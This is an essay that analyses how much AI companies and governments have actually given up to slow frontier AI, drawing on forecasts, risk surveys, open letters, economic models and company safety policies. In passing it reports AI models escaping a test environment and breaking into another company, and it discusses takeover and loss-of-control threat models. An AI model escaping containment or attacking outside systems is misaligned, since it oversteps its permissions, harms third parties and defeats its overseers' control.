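# The willingness of states and companies to bear costs to slow AI development

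## What is believed about advanced AI, and what slowing it would mean

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Many of the people who run or work at these companies believe that machines able to do most of what skilled people do are only years away, and that the machines they are trying to build could escape human control and possibly cause human extinction. Since 2023, some of them have joined academics and public figures in calling for caution. The debate over slowing AI is about whether companies should hold back their own work, whether governments should make them, and who would bear the costs.

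### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, and a frontier company builds such models. Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model acquires its general abilities from huge quantities of data. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training software strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Both stages use computing power ("compute"), as does inference, which means running a finished model for its users.

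Recursive self-improvement is AI building more capable AI, which then builds the next, with little or no human direction. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could design better machines. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Good attached the condition that the machine stay controllable enough. The essay also cautions that existing programs that rewrite parts of themselves do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration. People also use the phrase more loosely, for AI doing much of the work of AI research under human direction, which probably explains some of the disagreement about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

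### Ways to slow AI

People who want to slow AI can mean different things. A pause temporarily stops a specified kind of development. Pacing limits how fast capabilities grow without stopping their growth. A release delay holds a finished model back from customers for a time. A ban on superintelligence prohibits developing it but allows today's products. Limits on computing power restrict the main input to AI development, for instance by capping the share of its chips that a company may use to build new models.

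*How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a version of a pause in which companies would have to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers. They would keep earning money but could not train anything new. The pause would still be incomplete, because companies could stockpile training data for later and engineers could find ways to make inference cheaper.

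Its main pacing scheme relaxes the same rule. Companies would devote at least 70% of compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. They would also have to publish the code and results of their safety research, with limited exceptions. A regulator can hardly tell safety research from capabilities research, but a company that must share its discoveries with every competitor has little motive to pass off capabilities research as safety research. Another option would bar companies from using a model to help with AI research until at least nine months after it finished training. This would have little effect unless AI self-improvement turned out to be fast, so people who doubt that it will be fast might accept the rule.

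A release delay slows AI development less than any of these, because it does not by itself prevent a company from using the model in-house to build the next one. Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 after the model had found security flaws in widely used software. The flaws had gone undetected for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

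### How near

AI company leaders talk as if the decisive steps are close. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the company's code, warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, and called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organisation that could coordinate "slowing frontier development when needed", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the company's new model, Astra, might begin the AGI era, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek.

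Forecasts from outside the companies spread over decades. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record. It uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from April and May 2026. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a quarter of the probability falling before about 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

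These dates may be too late. The institute also asked the experts for the longest software task, measured in expert human hours, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Their median answer was 3.4 hours. A preview of Mythos reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed. However, software is only one occupation, and the institute's definition covers every desk job.

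AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when there will be "high-level machine intelligence", defined as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The project published the latest round in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024, before the events that alarmed people in 2026. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and researchers at frontier companies are probably under-represented.

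The exact years warrant caution because respondents evidently reacted to the wording of the questions as well as to the technology. When AI Impacts asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every *task*. Yet occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that can do all the tasks should be able to do more or less all the jobs.

The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Its August update, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), slightly shortened the expected wait. According to FutureSearch, two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, had pushed their dates for AGI back during 2025 and pulled them forward again in early 2026. The group stands out for how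 quickly it thinks AI could advance after the Automated Coder. In a worked example, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive work arrives 1.5 years later if nobody slows down.

AI researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 published AI researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of them believed it does, while 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. On self-improving AI, 26.2% said that it exists now and 35% put it three to 25 years away. The sample is small, but differing definitions can't easily explain the spread, since Cybernews gave everyone the same ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND,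 similarly finds that definitions explain part of the disagreement, but that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions. It also notes that some leaders of frontier companies expect AGI within one to four years.

### How dangerous

The best-known risk figure comes from AI Impacts, which asks researchers how likely it is that progress in AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer in 2023 was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. In the late 2024 survey, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Individual answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

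The Forecasting Research Institute's panel seems less worried, but it answered a different question. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) concerns a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert puts the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. A future in which everyone survives but nobody has any control over AI would count in the AI Impacts survey but not in this one, so the two sets of numbers can't be compared directly. The panel considers smaller disasters much more likely, with the median expert giving a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

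Higher estimates come from people who work on the problem full time. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% in a full-speed race, and at about 40% under regulation that limits each of three companies to roughly 1% risk a month. Its forecasters concede that this limit is "enormously high". By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone, potentially within a decade, did not seem unreasonable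 to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*.

Many of their colleagues disagree. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a survey in which the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors put the risk at 60–80%, others called the evidence for an AI catastrophe very weak, and a third group declined to give an estimate because too little is known. Worry and optimism also don't divide people neatly into camps. In the Cybernews poll, almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, but more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*).

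### Four public appeals

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said that the pause should be public and verifiable and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. It quoted OpenAI's earlier statement that at some point the most advanced efforts should agree to limit the growth of compute for new models, and replied, "That point is now." The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the letter did not call for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of existing products.

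The letter has 31,810 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Many leading figures in the industry did not sign it. Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). Most signers risked at most some ridicule, because the losses from a pause would have fallen on companies they did not run.

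Two months later the heads of those companies did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. It states that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, as well as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent scientists in the field. The statement committed them to nothing, because it names no action, deadline or responsible party, and a company could sign it and start a larger training run the same day. It is useful as evidence because, after May 2023, none of these men could claim that the danger had never occurred to him.

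In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a much stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Supporters ranged from Prince Harry and Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025) to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The institute's list of open letters shows 134,015 signatories. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said the statement was not a ban "in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The prominent supporters Hardin names include scientists, clergy, a retired admiral and several actors, but no current head of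 a frontier company.

"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter from employees of AI companies, was published on 28 July 2026, days after OpenAI revealed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company, Hugging Face. The commentator thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers warned that AI capabilities could accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who said of the signers he had talked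 to that "they don't want a pause".

More than 1,200 employees signed the letter within about a day, including Amodei and Pachocki. By one count that thezvi cites, the signatories included 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, so their employees were hardly defying them by signing. Some signatories may still have felt exposed, since 267 of the 1,134 on a first-day copy of the list, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. The copy was saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

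Of the four appeals, the people who would lose from a slowdown signed those that required little of them and mostly did not sign those that required a lot. Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks catastrophe likely, found the 2026 letter far too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% chance of collapse or one above 90%, the authorities would close it at once. The letter's defenders reply that nobody yet has the tools to slow all frontier AI development in an orderly way, and that a milder text attracted people who would never have signed a stronger one. Both points can be true, but calling for preparations to slow AI development requires much less sacrifice than slowing it.

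Disagreement among experts gives governments some excuse for waiting, but it gives frontier AI companies less of one, because their own leaders are among those who expect advanced AI soonest, and several of them signed a warning about extinction in 2023. Yet until 2026 almost none of these companies had made a large sacrifice to slow down, and events since July of that year have complicated that record but not clearly reversed it. Why have so many people with the power to act given up so little if they believe the danger is real and near?

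## When an action to slow AI counts as costly, and how much would be worth paying

Cancelling a training run costs an AI company money and time, while signing an open letter costs it almost nothing. Many actions fall somewhere between, such as delaying a product that wasn't ready or forbidding sales to a rival country. A costly action is a step that makes the actor itself lose money, position or power that it would otherwise have kept. Five questions help to tell whether a step meets that definition:

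1. Would the actor have done it anyway?
2. Who bears the loss?
3. Can outsiders check it?
4. Can the actor quietly reverse it?
5. How large is the loss, compared with the actor's revenue or its lead over competitors?

Whether a company would have acted anyway is the hardest of the five questions to answer, because nobody can observe what it would otherwise have done. A company may postpone a model because it is short of chips but say it did so out of caution. The actor must also bear the loss itself. When a government orders companies to slow down, their shareholders lose the most, although the government may lose tax revenue, military advantage or political support.

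Outsiders usually can't see what a company's data centres are doing, so they often have only its word that it has stopped training. A stop that a manager can undo with one email is also weaker than one the company can undo only by breaking a contract. The size of a sacrifice depends on the company making it. Donating $100 million to safety research would ruin most start-ups, but a company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in less than a day. Similarly, stopping for two weeks makes little difference to a company that is a year ahead of its competitors, but may erase the lead of one that is two weeks ahead.

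In 1997 the political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government in a crisis can show that it means what it says, given that a bluffing government will make the same threats as a serious one. It can sink costs, which means spending money now, for example on mobilising an army, that it won't get back whatever happens. Or it can tie its hands by doing something that costs little now but will cost a lot if it backs down. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally will look weak to voters if he then abandons it. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes them more likely to get stuck in a war.

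An AI company sinks costs when it abandons a half-finished training run, because it can't recover the electricity and months it used. It ties its hands when it signs a contract that imposes a large penalty for training a bigger model before a certain date. A promise to be careful does neither, unless customers, employees or courts would punish the company for breaking it. A company that makes a conditional commitment, such as an offer to slow down if its competitors do, loses nothing until they accept, so the offer is good evidence of its willingness to slow down only if backing out then would hurt it.

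A costly action doesn't necessarily make anyone safer. A company could waste a billion dollars without slowing AI, and a legislature can slow a whole industry while its members give up little. Cost matters as evidence of commitment because it is hard to fake. People who have already given something up for their stated beliefs are more likely to stick to them when caution requires more sacrifice.

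### The basic comparison

Slowing down pays for an actor if

(fall in the chance of catastrophe) × (loss the actor counts) > cost of slowing.

How much reason an actor has to slow AI depends on how much slowing it would reduce the chance of disaster, rather than on how high that chance is. Someone who thinks that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that a pause would reduce this to 49.9%, has less reason to pause than someone who thinks a pause would reduce a 5% chance to 4%. It also depends on how large a loss the actor considers the disaster to be, and the actor may not count the harm to most of the people who would suffer it.

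Someone who expects AGI soon won't necessarily favour slowing down, because the potential gains from continuing grow along with the danger. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) points out that the two are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to threaten human existence. Suppose a company believes that AGI is 30 years away. Pausing this year would barely affect the danger, but the company would also lose little, since it would have decades to catch up. If it comes to believe that AGI is two years away, a pause might do far more good, but losing a year could mean losing the most valuable market in history. If the benefit of pausing and the loss from it both grow tenfold, the company's decision stays the same.

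The belief that AGI is near probably gives society more reason to slow down and companies more reason to hurry. A society gains less from each further increase in wealth, while its members still have only one life each to lose. A company's owners value the last billion dollars nearly as much as the first, and being ahead matters more to them as AGI gets closer.

### How much risk the benefits could justify

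Jones's 2023 paper is about how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for what AI could give it. In his first model, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, five times the American norm, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society chooses how many years of this to take. Another year is worth it as long as

value of a year of life < growth rate ÷ yearly risk,

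where the value of a year of life is measured against a year's consumption. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about $250,000 to an American, or roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 10. Six is less than ten, so society should use the AI. But people put a higher price on a year of life as they get richer, and they should stop once it is worth ten years' consumption.

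How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should carry on for 40 years. By then they would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would have faced a one-in-three chance of extinction. Economists often assume more risk aversion. With a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, well-being approaches a ceiling however rich people become, and they should stop after four and a half years, having gained 57% in consumption at a 4% risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right-hand side falls to five, already below six, and they should never start. Jones describes the two risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to show how much a difference of one percentage point changes the result.

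In his second model, society runs a one-off risk when it adopts AI. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions. "Longer lives" means that AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
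|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, because wealth beyond a certain point adds so little to well-being. Oddly, this implies that rich people, including the executives of frontier companies, should be warier of AI than poor people. Longer lives can justify a larger risk because their value doesn't level off in the same way. Someone who expects AI to double lifespans could put the chance of extinction at 20% and still think it right to build.

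This is a serious argument for accepting risk but a weak one for going fast, because the model compares only AI now with AI never. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be better if the risk can be lowered in the meantime. On his numbers, halving a death rate of 1% saves one person in 200 each year, so if only lives count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than roughly half a percentage point. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model for the effective altruism community, adds the option of a pause for safety work and lets the economy grow without advanced AI. That growth weakens the case for taking high risks, because forgoing AI no longer means stagnation.

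Giving more weight to future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and a coefficient of 3, Jones finds that this lowers it from 2.6% to 0.9% if lifespans stay the same, and raises it from 26.9% to 91% if they double. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many would consider the chance that everyone dies worse, and would accept less risk.

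### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive and works out how much of its income a society should give up to make AI safer. He starts from Covid-19, which posed a mortality risk of around 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by working, travelling and shopping less. An earlier paper by Jones and two colleagues estimated that society would be willing to give up much more, 28% of GDP, to avoid a mortality risk of 0.44%. If experts think the risk from AI is at least as large as that from Covid-19, a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

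The reasoning is based on the value of a statistical life, the figure governments use to decide whether a safety measure is worth its price. American agencies use about $10 million, so a person should be willing to pay 1% of that, or $100,000, to avoid a 1% chance of death. This is more than a year of American GDP per person, which is around $85,000. Spread over 10 to 20 years, it would be 5–10% of income annually, if the money removed the entire risk.

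Spending probably wouldn't eliminate the risk of extinction from AI, so Jones builds a model in which it only partly works. A typical person divides income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which humanity may go extinct. Without any spending, the chance of extinction is 1%. Money can remove at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The model gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the uncertain values. The optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was justified in about 65% of the simulations. In a third, the best choice was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

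If the danger is five years away, the best amount to spend is 16.9% of GDP a year, compared with 10.2% if it is 20 years away. The society with five years still ends up with a higher remaining risk, 0.78% compared with 0.62%, because it has fewer years in which to spend.

These percentages look too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years of income, or nearly $90,000 a person even using Jones's figure of $56,000 for annual consumption. In return, each person's chance of dying falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to include ten years of spending in the reduction in risk, but only one year of spending in what people sacrifice. If all ten years count as a cost, the best amount to spend against a 1% risk is zero, and spending 15.8% of GDP is justified only if the risk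 is 10%. The median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey was also 10%, although the survey question was broader.

So the claim that a 1% risk justifies enormous spending is shaky, at least under these guesses about how effective the spending would be. The abstract of Jones's published chapter (2025) still describes spending at least 1% of GDP a year as justified in most of the scenarios considered. The estimate of willingness to pay is better supported, since it relies only on the ordinary value of a statistical life and no special concern for people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, similarly argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They add that arguments based on the far future go too far, because these would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today,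 which democratic governments could not adopt as policy.

The comparison with Covid-19 has limits, some of which Jones points out. The pandemic was short, and nobody showed that 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose. Self-interest also explains much of why people stayed at home in April 2020, since doing so reduced their own chance of catching the disease that week. But when a company stops training a model, most of the benefit goes to strangers.

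### The same sum for a country and for a company

Suppose a one-year pause by every frontier AI company would cut the chance of everyone dying by a tenth of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $10,000 to each American, or $3.4 trillion to a population of 340 million. If the pause would cost the country $500 billion in delayed products and lost profits, the country should pause, because the benefit is nearly seven times the cost. Counting people in other countries would strengthen the case.

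A hypothetical company worth $1 trillion, with 10,000 employees, would bear $50 billion of the cost. If it counts only its own losses, extinction would destroy its $1 trillion of value and $100 billion worth of employees' lives, at $10 million each. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a thousand is therefore worth $1.1 billion to the company, far less than the $50 billion it would pay, and it would get that benefit only if all its competitors stopped as well.

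Fear for their own lives wouldn't change the decision of the people in charge. Lowering a chief executive's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to him at the standard $10 million value of a life. If he values his life at $1 billion, it is worth $1 million, which is still small compared with what he might earn by winning the AI race.

Economists call losses that fall on outsiders externalities. Jones thinks AI companies' externalities are huge, that the outcome without intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and that a tax on AI chips to fund safety research is worth studying. The company and the country in the example can both be honest about the danger, do the arithmetic correctly and agree on every probability, yet still reach opposite decisions.

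### Whether inaction shows disbelief

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who trained models at Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts on X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...", then took up the common retort: "if they truly believe this, why are they still building it?" The comparison above shows several ways in which people who believed this might not stop, contrary to the assumption behind the retort.

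Coxon reports that executives and senior researchers express fear privately but choose sensible-sounding words for the press. If they thought the danger was small and exaggerated it to make their products sound powerful, we would expect them to sound more alarmed in public than in private. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, confirmed much of what Coxon wrote and added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). This testimony comes from two people, and Anthropic has always attracted employees who worry about AI, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry.

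They might instead think that slowing down would be useless or harmful. Coxon says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but believe no one else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy, because a company that stops alone gives the lead to whichever competitor worries least. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper written with AI assistance, draws on older game theory to argue that if each actor does better by continuing, no matter what the others do, all of them may continue even though they fully understand that they would be better off if everyone stopped. This does not establish that AI companies are in that position, and it is convenient for them to believe they are. Coxon saw no sign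 that Anthropic had compromised on safety to outlast its competitors, but sometimes sensed an excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China.

Developers also continue for money. Marks cites "commercial incentives", alongside the race, as part of the explanation. Someone motivated only by money, like the company in the example, can think extinction quite likely and still decline to pay to reduce its probability slightly.

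Finally, people can hold a belief without feeling its urgency. Coxon sees this at OpenAI, where he says many employees have not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Many people smoke despite knowing the statistics, and a researcher can sincerely put the risk of extinction at 10% in a survey and then return to everyday concerns.

These explanations can operate together, but they predict different behaviour. Someone who thinks that stopping alone is useless should welcome a rule that binds everybody and work to bring one about. Someone who thinks the danger is small should oppose such a rule. Someone who counts only their own losses will support whichever rules hurt their competitors more than themselves. Someone who doesn't feel the urgency may change their mind after a frightening accident, even if it teaches them nothing new.

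Inaction is still some evidence of disbelief, though often not much. Imagine an observer who thinks it equally likely that an executive does or doesn't believe in the danger. Suppose that all disbelievers in his position would keep building, and that 90% of believers would too, because of competition or money. If the executive keeps building, the observer should lower the chance that he believes from 50% to about 47%. If he gives up a fortune to stop, the observer should be almost certain that he believes, because a disbeliever would have no reason to do that.

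Refusing a precaution that demands little is more telling, because there are fewer good reasons to refuse it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that powerful AI could be only one or two years away and that governments should intervene as "surgically" as possible, since their measures can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may be right. That position is consistent if he wants strong evidence before imposing heavy burdens. But thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, replies that Anthropic has used such arguments against measures that were already surgical, citing California's SB 1047. If thezvi is right about that bill, Anthropic's resistance to it is harder to excuse than its failure to stop building.

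### Three hard cases

**A researcher resigns before his shares vest.** Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees there must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so he left with none, as he told Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. Researchers who resigned from other companies over safety had mostly worked there for years and had presumably kept their stock.

The timing of Coxon's resignation makes it good evidence, because someone who merely wanted a change could have waited eight weeks and collected the shares. The loss fell on Coxon himself and he can't reverse it, which makes it a sunk cost in Fearon's sense. He also tied his hands to some extent by announcing that he was leaving the industry, since a return would now be embarrassing. The main doubts are about how much he gave up and whether this can be checked, since Mills doesn't report what the shares would have been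 worth and the account of the loss comes from Coxon. He also still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before, so he has kept some financial interest in the race, although he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly.

The resignation is costly for Coxon but hardly so for Anthropic, which can hire another researcher. Its effect on the pace of AI depends on whom it persuades. His announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day. In it, he said that preventing a global race might require "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

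Two of his colleagues read the same warning and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. Marks said he stays because he hopes his safety research will reduce the risk. Neither gave up what Coxon did, so observers have less evidence of their sincerity. But people who think they can do more good inside the company would be expected to stay, so staying doesn't show that they believe the warning any less.

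**A company withholds a model that it could not safely sell.** Suppose selling the model would bring in $2 billion over the next few months, but the company also expects $1.5 billion in lawsuits, security work and lost customers if criminals misuse it. Withholding the model then costs the company $500 million, even if it publicly cites the full $2 billion. If the expected damage is instead $2.5 billion, the company is better off financially by waiting and would do so even without any concern for humanity. Press attention may also help the company, because describing a model as too dangerous to sell suggests that it is very capable.

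Outsiders can't check these figures, because only the company knows what it expected to gain or lose by releasing the model, and it can release the model whenever those expectations change. Withholding a model counts as a costly action to slow AI only to the extent that the company could have sold it profitably and doesn't use it to build the next one. If the company does use it that way, the delay may still protect the public and be entirely responsible, but it is mostly ordinary business prudence.

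**A state restricts only its rival.** A government that stops another country from buying advanced AI chips slows AI development there, and outsiders can read the rule. But the state would usually have done it anyway. TheWrap quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that if China were to pull ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Someone with that view would want to restrict China even if they thought AI was perfectly safe.

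When a state restricts chip sales to a rival, its own chipmakers lose revenue and the rival may retaliate. The state accepts these losses to stay ahead, so they are evidence of how much it values its lead, but little evidence of how much it fears the technology. The restriction would count as a costly action to slow AI only if the state also made concessions in return for the rival's restraint, such as placing the same limits on its own companies and admitting foreign inspectors to its data centres.

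## What AI companies have given up to slow down

Before 2026, frontier companies that wanted to show caution mostly promised to take precautions later. Anthropic published the first of these promises, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models by AI Safety Level (ASL) and set stronger safeguards for each higher level. Models of the time were ASL-2, and ASL-3 was the next level of danger. Anthropic pledged to pause if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had, which constrained it slightly because breaking the promise would be embarrassing.

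But Anthropic could also change its promises. In 2023 it said it would define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having done so. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The main version history on Anthropic's website did not flag the change, so readers had to open a marked-up PDF to find it. Anthropic later added that it had defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, though not the detailed "warning sign evaluations" it had originally promised.

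In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development. It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its safety policy to let it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system.

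The companies gave up nothing when they made these promises, and each could rewrite its policy on its own, but a written policy can still have some effect. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI then required its strictest safeguards for all work on Astra, and much of that work stopped until teams could meet them, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company the month before, so it might have done this without a framework, but the written threshold made it harder to do nothing.

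The companies' more recent promises are vaguer. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. On the same day, 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control by building it. Neither company named a test result that would make it stop. Mowshowitz, a commentator who publishes as thezvi, finds no explanation of how Amodei would notice that Anthropic had reached the point where it should stop.

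Anthropic's commitment to slow down also depends on what others do. On 26 October it filed an S-1, the document that contains its share prospectus. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever other companies do, but will pace its development only if the whole industry does. He also reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to slow this process, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has told investors it expects to lose to its rivals without it.

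### Models kept from customers

Delaying a release can cost a company more than making a promise, because withholding a finished model loses sales immediately, but some delays cost very little. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a free, downloadable model for the second time that summer. Altman said OpenAI needed to run more safety tests because it could not recall the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, after releasing them, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. OpenAI published the model the following month. Because the model was free, OpenAI lost hardly any revenue, though it lost some prestige and perhaps some developers' attention.

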